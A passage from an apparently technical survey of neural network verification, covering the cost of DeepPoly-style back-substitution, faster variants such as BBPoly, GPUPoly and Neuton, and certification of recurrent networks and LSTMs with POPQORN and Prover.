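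For all n neurons of a layer together, each step back takes n³ multiplications, and layer k has k − 1 layers before it. The whole network therefore takes

n³·(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = n³·L·(L − 1)/2

multiplications, or O(n³L²). Doubling the width makes the analysis about eight times as long, and doubling the depth makes it about four times as long. Interval arithmetic takes only O(n²L), because it uses each weight once per bound.

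ReluVal and Neurify instead carry forward equations written in terms of the network's d inputs. Each equation has d coefficients, so computing one layer's equations from the previous layer's takes n²·d multiplications, and the whole network takes O(n²dL). The total grows linearly with depth rather than quadratically because each layer reuses the equations of the layer before.

The table applies these counts to an ACAS Xu-type network and an MNIST classifier. It includes only the multiplications for the lower bounds of the hidden layers. The upper bounds require an equal number of additional multiplications.

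| Method | 5 inputs, six layers of 50 | 784 inputs, nine layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 12,750 | 476,800 |
| Equations carried forward | 62,500 | 251 million |
| Back-substitution | 1.3 million | 475 million |

Back-substitution takes 21 times as many multiplications as forward equations on the aircraft network, but less than twice as many on the digit classifier. Its final step, which rewrites the bounds in terms of the inputs, takes exactly as many as the whole forward method, and the products between hidden layers are extra. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and only 200 neurons per layer, so the final step is more than half of the total and the extra precision takes relatively little computation. In large image networks, a hidden layer can have far more neurons than the image has pixels, and the products between hidden layers then make up most of the multiplications.

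### Convolutional layers

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Suppose two successive layers each have 32 × 32 positions with 16 channels, or 16,384 neurons per layer, and the filters are 3 × 3. Each neuron away from the edges then depends on 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 neurons, less than 1% of the previous layer.

A program that treats the layer as dense needs 16,384³ multiplications, about 4.4 trillion, to take all 16,384 neurons one step back, and nearly all of them are by zero. If the program substitutes only the 144 coefficients per neuron that can be nonzero, each of which brings in 144 weights, it needs 20,736 multiplications per neuron and about 340 million for the layer, about 13,000 times fewer.

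The saving shrinks as the substitution goes further back, because the patch grows from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, then 7 × 7 and so on. After 16 such layers, it is wider than the image.

### Stopping before the inputs

DeepPoly can save time by stopping back-substitution at an intermediate layer. If it always stops after p layers and inserts that layer's concrete bounds, the total falls from O(n³L²) to O(n³pL). For the MNIST classifier in the table, p = 3 cuts the count from 475 million to 238 million, and the saving grows with depth.

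The small network from the earlier sections shows what stopping can lose. The upper expression for x11 takes five forms on its way back, and inserting the concrete bounds into each of them gives these results:

| Expression | Upper bound on x11 |
|---|---|
| x9 + x10 + 1 | 6 |
| x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 | 6 |
| 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 6 |
| 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 6 |
| x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

Here the entire gain comes from the last step, but larger networks seem to behave differently. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) limited the number of back-substitution steps on eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and each additional step narrowed the output intervals by less than the one before.

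Their measure averages over images, radii and outputs, but a small change in width can still determine whether a proof succeeds. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) instead measured precision as they varied p on 32 networks in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. Precision generally kept improving as p increased on networks with standard training, but it improved and then levelled off on networks trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common form of adversarial training. A fixed limit on p therefore risks losing more precision with some training methods than with others.

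A verifier can also compute a concrete bound at every step and keep the tightest. Under DeepPoly's original rules, the last bound is always at least as tight as the others, but an earlier one can be tighter if the verifier stores concrete bounds that are tighter than its expressions imply. Zhong and colleagues analyse the small network this way, with slope 1 at x3 and x4 and a lower bound of 0 on every ReLU output. Full substitution gives x7 ≥ 2·x1, and 2·x1 can be −2, while the concrete bounds of x5 and x6 give x7 ≥ 0. Keeping the second bound makes the ReLU on x7 stable. The output difference is then x5 + x6 + 1, which is at least 1, so the property holds. CROWN's choice of slopes, which failed on this network in the earlier comparison, therefore succeeds when the verifier keeps the tightest bound.

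DeepPoly can also substitute all the way back for only some of the neurons, but Singh and colleagues give no rule for choosing them.

### Block summaries

BBPoly, a verifier by Zhong and colleagues, back-substitutes all the way to the inputs but in fewer steps. It divides the network into blocks, usually of three weighted-sum layers with the ReLUs between them. When it analyses the last layer of a block, it expresses that layer in terms of the neurons at the start of the block and stores these expressions as the block's summary. Back-substitution from later layers then crosses the whole block in one step, and BBPoly can delete the expressions inside the block to free memory.

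Each block ends at a weighted sum rather than a ReLU, so a later expression passes through the ReLUs before it reaches the block's summary. The lower expression for a ReLU is often 0, which removes terms before the multiplication, the step that takes more computation.

A summary loses precision for the same reason as Neurify's forward equations, which is that it chooses between a neuron's lower and upper expressions before later layers have combined that neuron's coefficients. If one block of the small network runs from the inputs to x7 and x8, x6 has coefficient 1 in x7 and −1 in x8, so the summary's upper expression for x7 uses the upper bound of x6 and its upper expression for x8 uses the lower bound. The upper expression for x11 contains x7 + 0.5·x8, so it includes both bounds of x6. Layer-by-layer substitution first combines the two coefficients into 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and needs only the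 upper bound. The upper bound on x11 is therefore 6 with the summary and 5.5 without it. BBPoly has this loss only where one block meets the next, whereas Neurify has it at every layer.

Jumping over blocks reduces the running time by only a constant factor, so it remains O(n³L²). BBPoly can also limit the number of back-substitution steps, which reduces the running time to O(n³L). Crossing a block counts as a single step, so four steps can reach much further back than four layers. The limit does not apply to the last layer of each block, because the block's summary would otherwise be incomplete.

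A second version writes every summary in terms of the network's inputs. For a later layer, the analysis then substitutes back to the start of that layer's block and from there directly to the inputs, which also takes O(n³L) operations. This version combines back-substitution within blocks with forward propagation between them.

Zhong and colleagues compared DeepPoly with both versions, run without a step limit, on the first 100 test images of each dataset, using a 24-core processor. Each cell shows how many images the verifier proved robust and its average time per image.

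| Network | ε | DeepPoly | Block summaries | Summaries in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.005 | 92 (3.3 s) | 74 (2.8 s) | 66 (2.6 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) | 12 (3.1 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 0.02 | 89 (8.0 s) | 82 (6.1 s) | 82 (6.0 s) |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.12 | 93 (34 s) | 92 (19 s) | 91 (18 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.14 | 81 (139 s) | 77 (78 s) | 74 (78 s) |
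| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.16 | 28 (149 s) | 10 (85 s) | 6 (83 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.008 | 24 (91 s) | 21 (42 s) | 21 (38 s) |

Summaries roughly halve the time on the convolutional networks and usually lose only a few proofs. On the 9 × 200 network at ε = 0.01, they save 12% of the time but lose almost three quarters of the proofs. They also lose nearly two thirds of the proofs on ConvSuper at ε = 0.16, although Zhong and colleagues treat the 9 × 200 network as the exception. Increasing the block length from three layers to five raised the number of images BBPoly proved on the 9 × 200 network at ε = 0.01 to 37 and slightly reduced the time.

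The benefit is much larger on residual networks, which have skip connections and many more layers. Three such networks, trained with DiffAI, had 18 or 34 layers and between 558,000 and 967,000 neurons. DeepPoly did not finish any image within three hours at ε = 8/255. With summaries expressed in terms of the inputs, BBPoly verified 36 of 41 correctly classified images on the first network, 29 of 46 on the second and 22 of 39 on the third, in 16 to 29 minutes per image on average. Without the time limit, DeepPoly took about 41 hours for one image on ResNet18. On an image analysed by both programs at the smaller radius of 0.002, DeepPoly took about 29 hours and BBPoly took 22 minutes. Peak memory on ResNet18 was 11.4 GB for BBPoly and 20.6 GB for DeepPoly.

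### GPUPoly: back-substitution as matrix products

BBPoly gives up precision to run on a CPU. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* presents GPUPoly, which keeps DeepPoly's relaxation and precision and reorganises the calculation to suit a GPU.

Back-substitution can process a whole layer at once. The verifier stores the coefficients of each neuron's expression in one row of a matrix M, with one column for each neuron in the layer that the expressions currently refer to. If F is the matrix of that layer's weights, replacing every neuron by its weighted sum turns M into the product M·F. Before each product, the verifier passes M through the ReLUs, using the sign of each coefficient to choose between a ReLU's lower and upper bounding lines.

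For the upper bounds of x7 and x8 in the small network, M starts with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the coefficients of x5 and x6. With DeepPoly's slopes, the ReLU step halves each positive coefficient and sets the negative one to zero, so the rows become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The rows of F are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the weights that produce x3 and x4. The product MF has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Adding the constants gives the expressions x1 + 2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 from the DeepPoly section.

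GPUs multiply matrices efficiently, so this matrix form works well for dense networks. For convolutional networks, most of the time and memory would go to storing and multiplying zeros. The GPUPoly paper reports that implementations of the same analysis in general deep-learning libraries ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons.

### Tracking the neurons that matter

GPUPoly stores coefficients only for a neuron's dependence set, which contains the neurons that can appear in its expression after a given number of steps. In convolutional layers, this set is a block that includes all channels and has equal width and height W if the filters are square. W starts at 1, and each step back through a layer with filter width f and stride s changes it to

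(W − 1)·s + f.

The stride is the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. In the paper's example, a 6 × 6 × 2 layer feeds a 5 × 5 × 2 layer through filters of width 2, and that layer feeds a 3 × 3 × 2 layer through filters of width 3. Both use stride 1. For a neuron in the last layer, one step back gives W = 3, and the next gives W = (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4. The neuron's expression therefore needs 18 coefficients instead of 50 after the first step and 32 instead of 72 after the second.

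GPUPoly also needs the block's position. Without padding, the block's corner is at the original neuron's position multiplied by the strides of all the layers crossed so far. With the size and the corner, GPUPoly can pack each neuron's coefficients into a small dense array and use fast dense multiplication.

DeepPoly's CPU version already skips zeros by storing a list of neuron numbers with their coefficients. This format can represent any pattern of zeros, but a processor can't easily apply one instruction to many of its coefficients at once. GPUPoly can use the more compact format because the zeros in convolutional layers follow regular patterns.

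A residual network sends values from one layer along two branches and adds the results where the branches meet again. GPUPoly back-substitutes through each branch separately until it reaches the layer where they split. There it aligns the two blocks of coefficients, which can differ in size because the branches can use different filters, and adds them neuron by neuron. Adding them before going further back lets opposite effects of the two branches cancel.

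### Skipping stable neurons

DeepPoly performs back-substitution for every pre-activation, but many of the resulting bounds are tighter than necessary. If interval arithmetic places a pre-activation in [0.5, 9], its ReLU is stable, and tightening the interval to [2, 5] would not change DeepPoly's expression for the ReLU. Full back-substitution never uses the concrete bounds of a stable ReLU, so skipping back-substitution for these neurons does not loosen the final bounds.

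GPUPoly uses this observation as follows:

1. It runs interval arithmetic through the whole network to get initial bounds.
2. At each layer of ReLUs, it copies the rows of the neurons that still look unstable into a smaller matrix.
3. It substitutes back for those rows only. At regular points on the way, it computes concrete bounds and removes any neuron that has turned out to be stable.
4. It runs interval arithmetic forward again from the improved bounds, which may settle some neurons in later layers, and moves on to the next ReLU layer.

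The second step needs some care on a GPU because a separate thread handles each row, and the threads run in parallel. Each thread writes 1 if its row must stay and 0 if not, and the threads together compute running totals of these numbers. The totals give each remaining row its own place in the smaller matrix, so no two threads write to the same place. GPUPoly also records the original row numbers so that it can assign the new bounds to the right neurons.

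In the worst case, all neurons stay unstable, and GPUPoly does slightly more work than DeepPoly's method would. The savings depend on how the network was trained, as the results below show.

### Memory and rounding

A GPU has much less memory than a server. For the layer of 16,384 neurons described earlier, a dense matrix of double-precision coefficients would take about 2.1 GB. DeepPoly needs one matrix for lower bounds and one for upper bounds, and storing each coefficient as an interval doubles the size of both, for a total of 8.6 GB. The GPU in the experiments had 16 GB. When a matrix does not fit, GPUPoly processes it in chunks of rows, using the same mechanism that removes stable neurons. Chunking works because the substitution for each row is independent of the others.

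GPUPoly keeps DeepPoly's outward-rounded interval coefficients. Standard matrix libraries do not support this rounding, so GPUPoly uses its own multiplication routine. It also accounts for rounding in the network itself, which DeepPoly's printed rules only partly address. A poster for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* gives the example of adding 2⁻²⁴, 1 and −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order of the additions, because 1 + 2⁻²⁴ is not a representable number. GPUs may add numbers in different orders, so GPUPoly moves each term of a sum outward to the next representable number. Together, these precautions double the memory use and more than double the number of operations.

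### GPUPoly's results

DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor, and the other verifier ran on an Nvidia Tesla V100 GPU. The table covers five of the six networks compared, using the first 500 test images. Both verifiers proved the same number of images robust. The times are medians per image.

| Network | Training | Neurons | ε | Proved robust | DeepPoly | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | standard | 3,010 | 8/255 | 334 of 493 | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms |
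| MNIST, ConvSuper | standard | 88,000 | 8/255 | 428 of 495 | 271 s | 266 ms |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 48,000 | 0.3 | 441 of 487 | 12 s | 0.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | standard | 3,010 | 1/500 | 219 of 282 | 15 s | 8.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | DiffAI | 230,000 | 8/255 | 138 of 232 | 309 s | 4.5 ms |

These times make GPUPoly about 900 to 1,900 times faster on the networks with standard training, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 250. On the DiffAI networks, it is 22,000 to 68,000 times faster. The GPU alone would not explain this larger speedup, but DiffAI also leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can skip most of the back-substitution.

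The residual networks show this even more clearly. The sample was the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Training | Neurons | ε | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 311,000 | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 558,000 | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 311,000 | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.0 ms |
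| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 558,000 | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 967,000 | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The most quoted result is the last row, a proof for a network of almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. But that network classifies only 36% of the images correctly. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classifies 82% correctly, but verifying it takes more than 20,000 times as long as verifying the DiffAI version, even though the radius is about 16 times smaller. That smaller radius, 1/500, is about half a grey level, less than the smallest change possible in an ordinary 8-bit image.

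According to the poster, GPUPoly has the same runtime as DeepPoly on PGD networks. "DeepPoly" here presumably means DeepPoly's method without the skipping, since the paper has no CPU times for these networks. PGD training makes a network harder to attack but does not make its neurons stable over a region, so interval arithmetic can prove few of them stable.

The median time also does not reflect the slow cases on the DiffAI networks and others with certified training. Most images finish almost immediately, but the few for which skipping fails take orders of magnitude longer. Times cluster around the median on networks with standard or PGD training.

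The paper also tested CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only once, from the output. On three networks with standard training, CROWN-IBP proved none of about 25,000 images robust, while GPUPoly proved 20,695. The benefit of full back-substitution varied between networks trained with CROWN-IBP's own bounds. On one such MNIST network, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 images robust and GPUPoly proved 9,338, but CROWN-IBP was 15 times faster. On another such network, CROWN-IBP proved 4,071 and GPUPoly proved 7,122.

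### Neuton: generating the code from a definition

Each of these verifiers is written by hand for one analysis, so a researcher who changes the relaxation may have to rewrite much of the code. Neuton generates the code from a definition in ConstraintFlow, the language for specifying such analyses. The definition describes what happens at a single neuron, and DeepPoly's takes 27 lines. The generated code operates on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and handles a whole layer and many images at once.

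Singh and colleagues' paper on Neuton uses one step of DeepPoly's back-substitution as its running example. For each neuron in an expression, the step multiplies the neuron's coefficient by the neuron's own lower expression, then adds up the results. In tensor form, the expressions for a layer of m neurons are an m × n array, where n is the number of neurons in the whole network. The lower expressions of all the neurons form an n × n array. A direct translation repeats both arrays until they have the shape m × n × n, multiplies them entry by entry, and sums along the middle dimension.

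The definition does not include these repetitions, and choosing them wrongly can produce wrong bounds without an error message. For example, multiplying a 2 × 2 array by the vector (1, 2) could mean scaling either its rows or its columns by 1 and 2. Only one of these matches the definition, and the fixed rule that general tensor libraries apply may produce the other.

Neuton avoids this by recording which dimensions each value stores and how many times each dimension would have to repeat to cover the layer. When Neuton combines two values, it uses these records to determine which array to repeat and where. A sum over the neurons in an expression adds a dimension that Neuton must remove at the end, and the function inside the sum may add others. Neuton keeps the records on a stack so that it always removes the current sum's dimension.

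The direct translation would be wasteful. For the MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and nine layers of 200, the m × n × n array has about 1.3 billion entries, even if each hidden neuron is counted only once. Neuton therefore searches the generated program for patterns of repeating, multiplying and summing, and replaces them with a single matrix product that avoids building the large array. The full definition also chooses between lower and upper expressions by the sign of the coefficient w, which prevents this replacement. Neuton rewrites the choice as a sum of two products, one of which is always zero. Another rule simplifies the resulting factors to max(w, 0) and min(w, 0), so the generated code uses the back-substitution formula given in the DeepPoly paper.

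Most entries of these arrays are still zeros. Neuton stores the arrays in blocks that match the network's layers and chooses a format for each block based on its type. It keeps only the diagonal for a ReLU layer and one copy of the filter for a convolution. Existing sparse formats either ignore block structure or require all blocks to be the same size, and they assume that missing entries are zero. Neuton's format allows missing entries to have other values, because an analysis may start with bounds of −∞ and +∞.

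Singh and colleagues prove that the generated program computes the same value for each neuron as the definition does. The program is therefore sound if the definition is sound and the library functions it calls are correct.

### Neuton's measured speeds

The tests used 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from ERAN's collection, with a limit of 200 seconds per network, on a server with two Intel Xeon processors. For DeepPoly's analysis, Neuton's code was on average 13.3 times faster than ERAN and 7.5 times faster than IVAN, a library from the University of Illinois. It ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, a library with additional hand-written optimisations.

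The average for ERAN includes only networks that both programs finished. Across DeepPoly and DeepZ, ERAN timed out in 30 of 64 cases and Neuton in none, so Neuton's true advantage is probably larger. But ERAN analyses one image at a time, while Neuton processes batches of up to 100, which may explain part of the difference. The paper gives no times for GPUPoly.

Neuton's DeepPoly code also used less memory than the libraries. On six representative networks, auto_LiRPA needed 1.16 times as much and IVAN 2.13 times as much. Without the pattern replacements, Neuton's analyses that use back-substitution ran 32 times slower on average and needed 31 to 130 times as much memory. Replacing the sparse format with ordinary arrays slowed these analyses less, by a factor of 2.7 to 3.8.

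Because a variant needs only a new definition, Singh and colleagues could compare several ways of reducing DeepPoly's cost:

- ReuseCert stores intermediate expressions from back-substitution and reuses them in later layers, much as BBPoly reuses its summaries. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly.
- ZID uses DeepZ for the early layers, interval arithmetic for the middle ones and DeepPoly for the last. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network, with a mean precision of 51%. Interval arithmetic alone reached 23%.
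- SkipPoly replaces neurons by expressions from two layers back instead of one, which merges each ReLU with the weighted sum before it. The weighted sum is exact, so merging loses nothing, and SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks. It was at least as fast on half of them.

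## Recurrent networks, 2019 onward

A recurrent network processes a sequence one piece at a time, such as a word or a short slice of audio, and carries a hidden state from each piece to the next. It applies the same weights to every piece, so it can process sequences of any length. Back-substitution needs a fixed graph with a first and a last layer, so verifiers copy the network once for each time step, which turns a long sequence into a very deep network.

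### Unrolling

In the simplest design, the vanilla recurrent network, the hidden state at step t is

h_t = φ(W·h_{t−1} + V·x_t + b),

where x_t is the input at that step, or frame, and φ is an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. Writing the equation out for T steps, which is called unrolling, gives a feedforward network with T hidden layers. All the layers share W, V and b, and a new frame enters at each one.

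*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) carries linear bounds back through this graph. The substitution works as in an ordinary network, except that each step has its own input. When the verifier substitutes back through step t, the terms for the frame x_t stay in the expression, and only those for the previous hidden state need further substitution.

After the verifier substitutes back through the first time step, only frames and constants remain. If each frame can vary within its own ℓ_p ball, the verifier applies the formula from the DeepPoly section to each frame separately and adds the results.

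### How errors build up over time

The small network from the earlier sections is an unrolled recurrent network. Its two hidden layers have the same weights, so each is one time step of a network that starts in state (x1, x2) and receives no further input. Each step computes the sum and difference of the two state values, the pre-activations, and applies ReLU to each to get the new state. The table compares DeepPoly's bounds on the pre-activations with their true ranges when the network is extended to four steps.

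| Step | Sum, true range | Sum, DeepPoly | Difference, true range | Difference, DeepPoly | Total excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 1 |
| 3 | [0, 4] | [0, 4.5] | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] | 2.5 |
| 4 | [0, 4] | [0, 6.375] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 4] | 3.125 |

The total width of the true ranges is 8 at both the first and the fourth step, so the growing excess comes from the relaxations. At step 3, the difference is never negative in the real network, but earlier errors push its lower bound to −1, so DeepPoly relaxes a ReLU that is actually stable. This adds a new error to step 4.

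Back-substitution must pass through every step to keep these errors this small. If it stopped at step 3 and used the concrete bounds stored there, the step 4 intervals would be [−1, 7.5] and [−3, 5.5], with a total excess width of 9 instead of 3.125.

Sharing weights across time steps does not reduce the work, because each copy of a neuron has its own concrete bounds and needs its own relaxation. The number of passes back through earlier steps therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, from 6 for four steps to 990 for 45. It grows with depth in the same way in any network.

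### The LSTM and its products

Most of this research concerns the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which controls what it remembers by multiplying values by gates. An LSTM has a cell state c_t as well as a hidden state h_t. At each step it computes four weighted sums f, i, o and g from the current frame and the previous hidden state, then updates both states:

c_t = σ(f)·c_{t−1} + σ(i)·tanh(g)

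h_t = σ(o)·tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the products are taken entry by entry. The forget gate σ(f) sets how much of the old cell state the network keeps, the input gate σ(i) how much new information it adds, and the output gate σ(o) how much of the cell state it passes on.

DeepPoly's original transformers do not cover these products. Each one has two inputs, so its graph is a surface over a rectangle, not a curve over an interval. A verifier needs one plane below the surface and one above it:

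A·x + B·y + C ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A′·x + B′·y + C′

for every x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The term σ(f)·c_{t−1} needs similar planes for σ(x)·y. Constants would also be sound, but they would discard the dependence on x and y that back-substitution uses to cancel terms. The best planes have no closed formula, unlike the lines for a ReLU, and an LSTM needs many of them. One layer of 32 units over seven steps has up to 672 products, each with two planes.

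### POPQORN

Ko and colleagues describe POPQORN as the first method to certify robustness for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and gated recurrent units. It extends the backward bounds of Fast-Lin and CROWN, and finds each bounding plane by gradient descent on a constrained optimisation problem. A binary search then finds the largest ε it can certify.

The main experiment used MNIST images cut into sequences of 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives average L∞ radii for networks with 32 hidden units. CLEVER estimates the distance to the nearest misclassified input but gives no guarantee. The last column gives the size of the changes that an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack needed to succeed.

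| Network | Steps | POPQORN, certified | CLEVER, estimated | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.083 | 0.256 |
| Vanilla | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.084 | 0.242 |
| Vanilla | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.093 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.077 | 0.255 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.092 | 0.264 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.122 | 0.315 |

For L∞ changes, the set of allowed images is the same however the image is split, so the rows are comparable. Longer sequences reduce the certified radius by at least half, while the estimates and attack distances stay level or rise. The attack distance is about 13 times the certified radius at 4 steps and more than 30 times at 14. This suggests that the certified radius shrinks because the bounds get looser with length, not because the networks become more fragile.

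POPQORN was also slow. On 16 GPUs, computing bounds for 1,000 sequences took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14.

### Prover: fitting a plane and making it sound

Prover, the ETH Zurich verifier presented in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, keeps DeepPoly's back-substitution and replaces POPQORN's search for planes with a small linear program. To find a lower plane for a product h(x, y), it works as follows:

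1. It back-substitutes to find the concrete bounds of x and y, which define the rectangle.
2. It picks random points in the rectangle, 100 of them in the experiments.
3. It solves an LP for the A, B and C that minimise the total gap between surface and plane at those points, subject to the plane not being above the surface at any of them.
4. It finds the smallest value Δ of h(x, y) − (A·x + B·y + C) over the whole rectangle, and adds Δ to C.

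The LP alone doesn't give a sound bound, because the plane can rise above the surface between sample points. The last step fixes this. The smallest difference must occur at a corner or at a critical point on an edge or inside the rectangle, so Prover needs to check only those places.

For σ(x)·y with x in [−2, 2] and y in [0, 1], an LP that used only the four corners could return the lower plane 0.190·x + 0.881·y − 0.381, which touches the surface at three corners. On the edge y = 1, the surface minus the plane is σ(x) − 0.190·x − 0.5. This is smallest at x ≈ −1.07, where σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) = 0.190. The surface has height 0.256 there and the plane 0.297, so the plane is too high by 0.041. On the other three edges, the difference is linear and smallest at a corner. Any critical point inside the rectangle is a saddle, so it cannot be a minimum. Lowering the constant from −0.381 to −0.422 therefore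 makes the plane a sound lower bound over the whole rectangle.

For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior can contain a minimum. Setting both partial derivatives to zero and eliminating tanh(y) gives an equation in s = σ(x):

s⁴ − (2 + B)·s³ + (1 + 2B)·s² − B·s − A² = 0

This has at most four solutions, which Prover checks along with the edges and corners. Upper planes work the same way, with the inequalities reversed.

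Ryou and colleagues, who developed Prover, also show that as the number of sample points grows, the plane approaches the one that minimizes the volume between plane and surface. However, the best plane for one product can be a poor choice for the whole network, just as the best slope for a single ReLU can be.

### Combining several planes

Prover prepares five lower and five upper planes for each product. In each set of five, it fits one plane to samples from the whole rectangle and the other four to samples from the four triangles made by cutting the rectangle along each diagonal. It shifts every plane to make it sound on the whole rectangle, then uses a weighted average of each set.

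The average is sound if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Let P_1 to P_5 be lower planes for h, with weights w_1 to w_5. At every point of the rectangle,

Σ w_k·P_k ≤ Σ w_k·h = h.

The inequality requires non-negative weights, and the equality requires weights that add up to 1. In the example above, 0.119·y is another sound lower plane. At x = −2 and y = 0, it has height 0 and the shifted plane has height −0.803. Weights of 2 and −1 add up to 1, but they would put the combined plane at 0.803, above the surface, which is at 0. The Prover paper only requires the weights to add up to 1, but its algorithm computes them with softmax, which always gives positive weights.

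Since every allowed choice of weights is sound, Prover can tune them for the property being verified. For each wrong class, it uses back-substitution to compute a lower bound on the correct class's output minus the wrong class's, then adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise that bound. It stops when the bound becomes positive, or after 100 rounds in the experiments. POPQORN instead optimises each plane separately, without reference to the final property.

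### Bounding the speech preprocessing

A speech classifier usually converts the raw signal into a list of frequency strengths before passing it to the network. An attacker changes the raw signal, so the verifier has to bound this stage too. Prover splits it into four operations: a linear map that includes the Fourier transform, a square, another linear map that adds up the energy in each frequency band, and a logarithm. It needs to relax only the square and the logarithm, since the other two operations are linear.

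For x² on [l, u], the upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. Prover tilts this tangent or replaces it with a constant if it would fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. For log x, the lower line joins the ends, and the upper line is 2x/(l + u) − 1 + log((l + u)/2). The paper describes this upper line as parallel to the lower one, but the formula gives the tangent at the midpoint. The formula is correct, since a parallel line through that point would cut the curve.

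On recordings of spoken digits, Prover with a single plane per product certified 86% of inputs at the smallest perturbation. Replacing the lines for the square and logarithm with intervals reduced this to 61%. At a perturbation about three times larger, the same replacement reduced the share from 70% to 20%.

### Prover's results

Prover and POPQORN analysed the same LSTM, which had 32 hidden units and read each MNIST image as seven frames. The test allowed changes in one frame at a time, and it used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame. For changes in the first frame, Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160.

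All three methods certified smaller radii for early frames than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to errors from the first frame passing through every later step. The experiment does not rule out that the network is also more sensitive to early frames.

The next table covers changes of up to 0.01 in every pixel of every frame, on the first 100 correctly classified images.

| Frames | Hidden units | LSTM layers | Single planes, proved | Weighted planes, proved | Weighted planes (s) |
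|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Going from four frames to seven reduces precision far more than adding layers or units does. Weighted planes help most in networks with several LSTM layers, and they help more at larger radii. At 0.013, single planes certified 39% of images on the two-layer network, while weighted planes certified 89%.

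For speech, the paper measures changes in decibels relative to the loudest sample in the recording. At −80 dB, each sample can change by up to 1/10,000 of the loudest sample's amplitude. The digit classifier had two LSTM layers of 32 units, took an average of 14.7 frames per recording as input and was 83.6% accurate. At −70 dB, the verifier certified about twice as many recordings with weighted planes as with single planes.

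A second speech classifier, with two layers of 50 units, distinguished 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. Prover certified 75% of the classifier's inputs for perturbations of −110 dB and 46% for perturbations of −100 dB. Even a −100 dB perturbation is at most 1/100,000 of the full range, which is smaller than one step in an ordinary 16-bit recording (1/32,768). The proofs were the first for speech classifiers of this kind, but they do not cover noise that a listener could hear.

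The largest network had four LSTM layers of 256 units and recognised six human activities with 88% accuracy from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data. Weighted planes again certified more inputs than single planes at every radius. Runs were faster than for speech, because Prover repeats back-substitution for each wrong class and this network has only five.

### Later verifiers for recurrent networks

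Cert-RNN, which Du and colleagues presented in 2021, uses zonotopes instead of separate lower and upper bounds. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), it preserves correlations between variables as it passes the zonotope through a vanilla network or an LSTM. *RNN-Guard* (2023) describes Cert-RNN as more precise and efficient than POPQORN, though Du worked on both Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard. The RNN-Guard verifier combines zonotopes with intervals and targets attacks that change many frames.

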